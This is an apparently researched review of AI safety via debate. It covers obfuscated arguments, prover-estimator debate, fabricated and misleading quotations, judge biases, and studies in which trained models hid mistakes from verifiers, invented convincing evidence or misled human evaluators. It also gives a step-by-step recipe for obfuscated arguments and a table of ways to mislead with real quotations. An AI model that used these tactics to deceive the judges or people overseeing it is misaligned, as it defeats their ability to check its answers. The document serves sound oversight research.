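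Prompting added 2.29 points, about as much as selection did for the open models. A good instruction can change behaviour a great deal. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. But the researchers took their prompts from existing theories of persuasion, and some worked less well than simply telling models to be persuasive. These included prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values and to draw out the listener's views before arguing.

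A model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation of 0.84). In the open models, selecting for persuasion reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, whereas imitation raised it by 4.89. The information prompt lowered accuracy more. The March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with that prompt and 78% with the others.

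The study also compared that version of GPT-4o with one from August 2024. The two were thought to be similar in size, but OpenAI had post-trained them differently. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. This is the study's clearest sign that changing a model's weights can make it both more persuasive and less accurate, although the comparison can't show which part of OpenAI's training was responsible.

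Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims helped to persuade anyone, so these claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. When the team told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive (a change of −0.73 points, p = 0.157). There was no opponent in the conversation, so refutation can't explain why the fabrications didn't help. The instruction may have changed too little to matter, or the models may already have had enough true or half-true things to say.

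## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate

The obfuscated argument emerged from debates between people. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) used human debaters and judges to test the game that Irving and colleagues had proposed. The questions were physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The team found many of the judges it recruited online inattentive, so it began accepting only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

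Dishonest debaters first won with simpler tactics, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some dodged questions and steered the debate away from their weak points, so the team introduced a fixed format. Each debater lists claims that support an answer, the opponent objects to some of them, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. The debate narrows until it reaches a claim small enough for the judge to decide, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. Others made true claims that added up to a misleading picture, so the team let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer.

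None of the fixes stopped one tactic, the obfuscated argument. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, for every physics question they had been studying, a dishonest debater could build an argument whose flaw nobody could locate.

The published evidence is qualitative. It includes examples of the arguments, but no win rates or count of debates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". The experiments therefore show that a few people who thought hard about the game found this tactic and could not find a remedy, but not how often it would beat a well-prepared opponent.

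### How to build one

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, a debater defending an answer picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help prove the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the false answer is easy to support.

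They also give an exact version in formal logic. Suppose a statement F is false and both debaters know it. The liar picks another statement, A, that neither of them can settle and that has an even chance of being true. A could be the statement that a certain digit of π, too far along for anyone to compute, is odd. The liar then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these claims imply F. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one claim is wrong, but the honest debater would need to know the digit to say which.

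The liar now defends each claim with the help of two more unsettled statements, B and C. Claim 1 splits into "if B, then A" (claim 1.1) and "if claim 1.1 is true, then A is true" (claim 1.2). Claim 2 splits into "if C, then claim 2" (claim 2.1) and "if claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true" (claim 2.2). Again only one of the four is false:

| The facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | 1.1 |
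| A is false, B is false | 1.2 |
| A is true, C is true | 2.1 |
| A is true, C is false | 2.2 |

In the top row, for example, claim 1.1 has a true condition and a false conclusion, so it is false. Claim 1.2 has a false condition, which makes it true in formal logic, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 are true because claim 2 is. If A, B and C are independent, all four rows are equally likely. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After eight rounds there are 256 claims, and the honest debater can say only that each has a 1 in 256 chance of being the false one.

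A judge would reject a digit of π as irrelevant to a question about an iceberg. A physics argument of this kind is harder to write, because every subclaim has to be relevant and yet unclear to an opponent who knows physics. In the physics examples that Barnes and Christiano published, they saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every claim.

### Why cross-examination did not stop it

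The team had introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. Some dishonest debaters used a vague term early in the debate and chose its meaning later, once they knew which one helped them. With cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater after each statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. Researchers can't copy a person, so in one version a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

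A debater who lies by being ambiguous can either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed flaw to attack, or answer differently at different times, which lets the opponent show the judge a contradiction.

A liar with an obfuscated argument can specify every detail in advance at no risk. In the logic example, A, B and C have precise meanings, and a saved copy of the liar would explain them exactly as the original did. Cross-examination relies on the honest debater recognising the flaw once the liar can no longer change the argument, and here the honest debater can't. Asking the liar where the flaw is wouldn't help either, because the liar doesn't know.

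### Five checks out of 200 steps

Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check five chosen at random. The chance of finding the false step is 5/200, or 2.5%. The other 97.5% of the time, the judge sees five correct steps, just as with an honest argument. A judge who initially thought honest and obfuscated arguments equally likely would then put the chance of honesty at 50.6%. To find the false step 95% of the time, the judge would have to check 190 steps, so the debate would save hardly any work.

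The honest debater could object that the argument is too complicated to trust. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. If the judge accepts the objection, long honest arguments lose, and if the judge rejects it, obfuscated ones win.

Honest arguments in the physics debates were long. Barnes and Christiano show two that had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The honest side could often win on the smallest claims only if the judge was at least 99% sure of them, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Small doubts also add up. If each of 30 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74%, and for 200 steps it is 13%.

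Obfuscated arguments don't reflect how the debater reached the conclusion, but this may not give them away, because an honest argument can have the same feature. An honest physicist may see an answer through intuition built up over many problems, and then have to construct a much longer argument that a layperson can follow. The physicist may also sense that the opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but the judge can't check that feeling.

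One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand and quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write out. Debate was supposed to handle far longer arguments.

If the honest debater can persuade the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the argument, the opponent's failure to name one counts in the argument's favour. Barnes and Christiano's problem arises when the honest debater can't show that the opponent would have found a flaw, either because it isn't true or because the reasons for believing it are hard to explain.

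### A cheap lie with an expensive rebuttal

In the computational version of the problem, the liar breaks an easy question into parts that are very hard to answer. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. The honest debater cites the test. The liar claims that the number is prime, picks some value X, and argues that it has no factor below X and none above X.

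At least one of those claims is false. If the honest debater could always tell which, they could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, but no known method can find one in a practical amount of time. The liar only has to divide up a range of numbers. Irving and colleagues had used the same halving to show how an opponent could expose a false count of primes, but they assumed the opponent knew which half was wrong.

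Barnes and Christiano doubt that this lie would work, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They use it to show a problem with the theory, which assumes debaters have unlimited computing power when it concludes that debate can settle any question in PSPACE. They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in a smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check quickly with some use of random choices.

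*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a possible defence in which the honest debater multiplies two primes of their own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the liar whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no, the honest debater reveals the factor to show that the liar can't actually answer such questions. But this requires the honest debater to invent a similar problem whose solution they already know. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, inventing a solved example is as hard as solving one. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know", and according to the reply, nobody knew how to make this version of the protocol work.

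### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Their prover does the proposer's job of giving an answer and defending it. An estimator replaces the critic, and instead of attacking steps it only says how likely they are to be true. A debate runs as follows:

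1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round, and in the last round the human judge decides whether it is true.

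The prover gains an amount equal to the estimator's error if it correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low, and loses that amount otherwise. In the last round, the judge's decision determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is the difference between the probability the estimator gave a claim and the probability implied by its later estimates for the claim's parts. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the gain from exposing the estimator's error in a late round outweighs any earlier losses. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when the estimator agrees with the prover's answer.

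In a simplified version with one round, the estimator knows that one of the argument's 200 steps is false but not which, so it gives each step a 99.5% chance of being true. The dishonest prover picks a step and says that 99.5% is too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 0.005, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.995. The step is true 199 times out of 200, so the prover's average gain from lying is 0.995 × 0.005 − 0.005 × 0.995 = 0, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

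If all 200 steps are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities, the honest prover gains 0.005 every time. Honesty scores only slightly better than lying, and the whole difference comes from the one debate in 200 in which the liar picks the false step. When every step has to hold, the new rules expose a liar no faster than checking one step at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a condition they call ρ-stability. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the answer to the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are arranged. For the 200-step argument, ρ is 200, because a 0.5% error rate on each step can be arranged so that some step always fails.

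In one example of a stable argument, 200 of 300 studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of the studies find this. The claim is false if 50 of the 200 favourable studies are wrong. If those 50 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the claim is certain to fail. The ratio of the second probability to the first, ρ, is therefore 1/0.25, or 4.

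In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument provably earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where *d* is the depth of the debate, however capable the estimator is. For any prover, there is also provably an estimator that needs only moderately more computation than the prover and holds the prover's average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. So if the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

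Stability matters only for the guarantee that honest provers can win. A dishonest prover can't win with an unstable argument, but an honest prover who has no stable argument will also lose.

When arguments are stable, efficiency can improve greatly. With five subclaims per round and six rounds, there are 15,625 possible endpoints, so an opponent choosing its path at random might need that many debates to find a single flaw. With ρ = 2, a useful training signal should appear after on the order of 64 (2⁶) debates.

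The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. According to the paper, this procedure can't actually be run, so a training run would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2 to the power 3 × *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee covers average payoffs, not the result of any one debate.

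The version of the theorem released in June 2025 also contained an error. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability.

### Do honest arguments tend to be stable?

Barnes discussed the earlier version in a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. She had always seen the problem as telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones. A judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated avoids being fooled but also rejects long honest ones. She said the new protocol does not solve the examples in the original post.

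Irving agreed with her. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, was less sure. He thought most people who knew about the problem would not have realised that it threatened only honest arguments, so the paper should change their minds quite a lot.

How serious this problem is depends on how many true answers have a stable argument. Barnes suggested that her experiments may make it look worse than it is, because her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics. They could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. On a question about an iceberg, for example, a debater might argue separately from forces, from energy and from a simple experiment, so that an error in one argument would not affect the other two. Brown-Cohen and Irving likewise said, using the older definition of stability, that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. The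 judge would still need some reason to believe that the evidence is independent.

Barnes also thought it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. But she mentioned a model that has learned to translate without seeing any paired translations, which may be able to identify a correct translation without having a compact argument for it. Mathematical proofs are another difficult case, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling proofs separately, by having debaters write them in a language such as Lean that a computer can check.

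Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could show whether the debaters could find a flaw if there was one. A judge could then trust some long, unstable arguments, such as a proof that both debaters understand well.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate with small language models. Their experiment supports only the conclusion that the models barely learned anything. This is much weaker than the abstract's claim that the models "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into uninformative play.

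Both debaters started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters, and the team also tried versions with three and eight billion. They debated questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. Training lasted up to 100 iterations for the smallest model. The estimator learned from the judges' labels at every iteration, but the prover received a reinforcement-learning update only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times at most.

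The smallest prover changed very little from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The larger models did not do noticeably better, and the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the story.

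Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its likely causes. They acknowledge that they did not measure obfuscation. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts also can't hide a flaw among them. The result suggests that the protocol is hard to get working with small models, but it provides very little evidence about whether the protocol would defeat an obfuscated argument.

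### A model trained to hide mistakes

An older experiment comes closer to showing what a trained liar might do, though it wasn't a debate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. They alternated between training a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct and training a prover to write solutions. They prompted the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

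Over several rounds, the mistakes in the sneaky solutions became subtler. GPT-4 rated more of their individual steps as correct, and people working under time pressure became worse at judging them. Meanwhile, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful solutions. So a model rewarded in training for getting wrong answers past a verifier can get better at it, and the skill carries over to people it was never trained against.

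An argument is obfuscated only if even a careful opponent of equal ability couldn't find its flaw, so a subtle mistake is not enough. An opponent who reworks a school mathematics problem can usually find the wrong step and show it to the judge. The people in this experiment were short of time, and they had no such opponent because they saw one solution at a time. It also matters little whether the liar knows where the mistake is. A model may write a bad step without noticing it, but debate has still worked if its opponent notices.

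The same distinction limits what researchers can learn from datasets of known errors. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts marked specific errors. The dataset can show how well a model finds mistakes that an expert can locate, but a model could do very well on it and still be unable to rebut an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

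### What a model would need to find the strategy

To use this strategy deliberately, a debater must judge which claims its opponent can't settle. Self-play makes this easier because the opponent is the same model, so the debater's own uncertainty is a good guide to its opponent's. The debater must also keep a long argument consistent and make each part sound relevant.

The strategy also depends on the debate's format and questions. Khan and colleagues used three speeches of 150 words, which leave little room for a long argument unless the debate examines one branch at a time. Questions about stories are also a poor fit, since an opponent can settle many claims by finding the right line in the text. The strategy needs questions where knowing the answer is easier than finding the error in an argument against it.

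Barnes and Christiano noticed that obfuscated arguments were less obviously useful in free-form debates, where a liar could rely on ambiguity, change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent. The tactic stood out in their structured debates, where the rules had ruled out those easier tactics. Language models debating before a judge with obvious weaknesses may never need obfuscated arguments, because simpler tactics can work.

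Obfuscation emerged in human debates, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that play could drift towards it in some settings. This worry is reasonable, but the people in those debates could plan the tactic before using it. Reinforcement learning may miss it if partial versions lose debates, as the previous section explained. A model that reasons at length before speaking might plan the tactic as a person would, or might have learned it from a description that has been public since 2020.

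No published debate between language models appears to have clearly shown an obfuscated argument in the strict sense. This is only weak evidence that models can't produce one, because few experiments could have detected it. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original work had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem, and that he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets that would probe it. Barnes wanted experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate, and wanted them to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin.

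Researchers could test this fairly directly without any training. They could give a capable model the recipe and have it argue for false answers to questions that its opponent can answer correctly. They could then tell the opponent that the argument contains a false step and ask where it is. If the opponent usually finds it, the arguments are only subtle. If the opponent does no better than guessing, and the judge can't tell these arguments from honest ones of the same length, the models can already do what the people did in 2020.

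## Fabricated and misleading quotations

A judge who can't read the story being debated has to take most of what the debaters write on trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, the dishonest debater could make up an alternative plot in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. A verified quotation is more useful because the judge knows the words are in the story, whichever debater quotes them.

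Of the 16 human judges who answered the team's survey, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. The team also ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo judged from quotations alone, from arguments alone, or from both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate because the arguments helped the dishonest side more. The main experiments still allowed both, since debates made up only of quotations would be hard to read and unlike how people use these models.

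### How the automatic check works

Khan and colleagues prompt debaters to put each quotation inside tags. A program converts the quotation and the story to lower case, removes the punctuation from both, and looks for an exact match. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds one and as unverified otherwise. The program ignores anything outside the tags, so the judge is supposed to distrust untagged quotations too. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

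Quotations counted towards the word limit, which was 150 for debaters and 300 for consultants. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used a separate limit for quotations. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of quotations, and the judge saw the verified text highlighted in yellow. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal up to about 1.8% of a story per round.

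Exact matching checks a quotation's wording but not its meaning. A quotation fails if one word is wrong or if an ellipsis joins two separate parts of a sentence, but a fragment passes no matter where the debater cuts it. Because the program ignores punctuation, it can't distinguish dialogue from narration, and a question passes as a statement if the debater drops the question mark. The program also compares quotations only with the story, so it would miss when a debater misquotes its opponent, as one trained critic learned to do.

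### Four ways to mislead with real text

Suppose a story contains this invented passage:

> Ten years earlier, a spring flood had torn the sluice gate off its hinges. This time the gate was new. Marek waited until the miller's lamp went out, then wound the gate open. By morning the lower fields were under water. "The river broke it," he told the miller, who was the only one to believe it.

The question is why the fields flooded. The correct answer is that Marek opened the gate, and the false answer is that the river broke it. If the dishonest side invents the line "The river smashed the gate to pieces", the check will mark it as unverified. But the check does nothing to stop any of these:

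| Method | What the dishonest side does | How the honest side can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a sentence short | Quotes "the river had broken the gate" | Quotes the whole sentence, starting from "The miller was the only one who believed" |
| Presenting a character's lie as fact | Quotes "The river broke it" | Extends the quotation to include "he told the miller" |
| Using a line from the wrong scene | Quotes "a spring flood had torn the sluice gate off its hinges" | Quotes "Ten years earlier" and "This time the gate was new" |
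| Leaving out the decisive line | Never mentions what Marek did that night | Quotes "then he wound the gate open" |

The line about Marek opening the gate rebuts all the misleading quotations. If the honest side finds that line, it can spend most of its speech on it. Otherwise, it has to explain away three verified quotations in 150 words, and the judge can't check most of the explanation.

Some questions have no single line in the text that settles them. Khan and colleagues found that, among debates that misled human judges, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% and required a large inference or a guess beyond the text in 14%. An honest debater has to argue such questions from context, which the quotation check doesn't cover.

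A line from the wrong scene may be especially hard for a judge to notice, because a "verified" label doesn't show where in the story the words appear. Michael and colleagues partly addressed this by listing the quotations in story order beside the debate. In the example, that list would put the old flood first, but it wouldn't show that ten years had passed. A stricter tool could print the sentences around every quotation, though these would take the judge longer to read.

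### What the check prevents researchers from measuring

When a protocol exposes every invented quotation, an experiment can't show how often a liar would otherwise invent quotations or how often the invented ones would work. Khan and colleagues counted fake quotations, which they defined as quotations of more than seven words with no resemblance to the text. But they warned debaters in the prompt that an external checker would label each quotation, so the count shows only how often the models misquoted the story despite the warning. Some of those misquotations may have been mistakes.

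Best-of-N sampling didn't test fabrication either. The tool labelled the quotations in each candidate speech before the scoring model chose the most persuasive one, so a speech with an invented quotation was at a disadvantage. Debaters that used this selection quoted more verified text, but that doesn't show that persuasive debaters are more honest, because the labels had made verified quotations more persuasive.

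The test with arguments alone comes closest to measuring what the check prevents. Judge accuracy fell, and the team thought this was because the dishonest side could lie more easily. But those debaters had no quotations to fake. A more direct experiment would run the same check without telling the debaters or the judge. Researchers could then count the quotations on each side that don't match the story and see how often the debaters who used them won.

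### How well people lie with real quotations

Michael and colleagues studied people who were good at arguing. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and most of the others were members of the research team. They debated the same kind of questions about stories that Khan and colleagues later used. The judge could comment and ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop.

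A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave the correct answer 80% after two extra rounds would score about −0.42. This rewarded honest probabilities but also gave judges a reason to stop early. Consultants had double the space for text and quotations.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The team estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the team added consultancy late in the project and the mix of participants changed over time.

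Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges saw real quotations, and slightly more new quoted text per round than in debates (402 characters against 362), but the consultant chose all of it. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges couldn't get the key evidence from the dishonest consultant.

A debate opponent can supply missing evidence, but the honest side still failed to present something important in 46% of the debates that misled the judge. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest side appealed to a false intuition. A third of the mistakes came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, which gave the honest side no chance to reply. These percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format.

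The same study tested prompted GPT-4, whose dishonest consultancies deceived the judge only 13% of the time, about a third as often as people's did. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because its badly told lies gave it away. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. Michael and colleagues say that honesty training may partly explain the weak lies, and that they may not have optimised the prompt enough.

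Newer models are probably much better at this, but the result shows how far a prompted model can fall short of a skilled liar given the same story and rules. Training doesn't automatically fix this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, consultants became more repetitive during training, until most of the quotations in their second speech were repeated from their first.

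Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters may also have missed a strong way to defend false answers, or given up on one too easily. Reading the transcripts wouldn't settle this, because the reader would have to invent the strategy and then guess whether the judge would fall for it. The researchers recommend putting more optimisation pressure on debaters to find out.

### Training a model on human approval

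Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model would learn to mislead without being told to. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using rewards from a second model that predicted human approval. They tried two versions of this reward model, one based on judgements from the study by Khan and colleagues and the other on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models. They also trained a coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, and rewarded it when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem.

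People then evaluated the outputs from before and after training. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could see the text. For code, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
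|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on debate judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward based on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Code | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Llama-2-7B invented evidence before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing after training. On a question about funding open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers, which caused problems even for evaluators who tried to check them. Its arguments became more consistent, and their causal errors became subtler. On code, wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

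In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later seriously challenged the question-answering result. They found that the code had cut the passages very short. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

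The critics then switched to Llama 3.1, changed the prompts, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Chandna and colleagues tested only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also found that about a third of the coding problem descriptions were cut off and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people who evaluate models don't have full information either.

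This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on human approval teaches a model to mislead. But the flawed setup resembles a debate about a hidden story with no quotation check and no opponent, and the model learned to make false evidence more convincing in that setup. Because the model usually couldn't see the relevant text, it had few real quotations to use. The experiment therefore can't show whether a debater that had read the whole story would invent evidence or select real quotations. The human evaluators had the passage, but they often couldn't catch the problem in three minutes.

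A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a modest effect of the same kind when it compared AI assistants before and after training on human feedback. On questions about politics, unverified claims increased by 4.2% and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements) increased by 4.1%. These assistants had no opponent to correct them.

### When partial checking helps the dishonest side

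A judge who can't read the source may still be able to check a few claims by asking a model that can. One small experiment by a single researcher suggests that this can make the judge worse. Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, with three debates per question. The judge was either another copy of that model or a smaller 8B model. It could ask a further copy, which had read the description of the world, whether particular statements from the debate were true. The dishonest side won this share of the debates:

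| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

The 8B judge's increase with one question could easily be chance. The 20-question result comes from only 39 debates, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%. The 70B judge's increase from 1.9% to around 9% is less likely to be chance.

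The researcher looked at debates that the judge got right when it couldn't ask questions and wrong when it could. In about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, the judge had asked a checking model about a statement by the honest side that was true or nearly true, and the checking model had answered "no". One description included a government's payment of a penalty but not whether the government had disputed the penalty. The judge asked whether the government had paid "without dispute", and the checking model wrongly answered "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of the cases for the 8B judge, the judge had confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and taken this as support for the false answer.

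A more careful checking model would probably fix many of the wrong "no" answers. True but irrelevant statements are a more lasting problem, because a dishonest debater can supply any number of them, just as it can supply real quotations from the wrong scene. The debaters weren't adapting to the checks, since the experiment used the same transcripts for zero, one, two and five questions. A debater trained against such a judge could learn to include harmless facts that the judge is likely to check.

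Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a passed check should count as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 40 requirements, but the schedule fails one. A user who checks one requirement at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the failure, but if the model chooses which requirement to show, the chance can be zero. A quotation chosen by the dishonest side has the same problem, because it will pass the check whether or not the answer is true.

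Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If a checker rejects 5% of true statements and its errors are independent, an honest debater has about a 77% chance of passing five checks. Partial checking is therefore most likely to help the dishonest side when that side can influence what the judge checks, or when the judge gives credit for irrelevant facts or treats one failed check as proof of a lie.

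In the debates with no questions, the 70B judge had no way to catch an invented fact, yet the dishonest side won only 1.9% of the time. In the researcher's published sample debate, the dishonest side accepted the honest side's production figures and argued only that they were misleading, although it could have made up its own.

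## Exploiting the judge's known biases

A quotation check limits what debaters can claim about a text, but it doesn't stop them from exploiting a judge who prefers longer speeches or trusts whichever side sounds more expert. Debaters who do this may not have to say anything false, which can leave the honest side with nothing to refute.

### Length, order, authority and tone

The most direct recent test of these biases in debate, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), used human judges. Each of the 369 judges saw one written debate about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. A language model wrote a plain version of each debate, then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a particular bias and left the opponent's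 speeches unchanged. The rewritten side was correct in only some of the debates.

Overall, the rewritten side's win rate rose by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to take a side from winning half its debates to winning about 59%. The team had screened the rewrites with six model judges and kept only those that moved at least one judge towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The result therefore applies to speeches selected for swaying judges, and a debater trained on verdicts would also produce such speeches.

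Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so length alone may not explain the gain. Khan and colleagues had set strict word limits to prevent this problem.

Professional-sounding jargon, the closest test of apparent authority, gained 7.2 points. Getting the judge to fixate on an early piece of information gained 9.2 points, and logical fallacies gained 7.1. None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, and the study can't show which is strongest.

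Speaking order seemed to matter more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). The first speaker therefore won about six in ten verdicts, and overall accuracy was around 52%, barely better than guessing. However, the researchers never swapped the order within a story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and the two where it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

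Model judges may instead favour whoever speaks last. In the 2025 study of debaters' beliefs described earlier, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the second speaker won more often than chance in most pairings. A debater can't usually choose when it speaks, but the last speaker can save an argument until the opponent can no longer answer it. Having both sides speak simultaneously is fairer, although neither can then answer the other's final speech.

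No recent study appears to have isolated the effect of a confident or emphatic tone in debate, for either people or models. Some designers try to limit the influence of tone by instructing the judge. Under the judging rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the judge must ignore speaking style and discount replies that a debater leaves until its final speech. But model judges don't always follow such instructions. Some believed unverified quotations after Khan and colleagues had told them not to.

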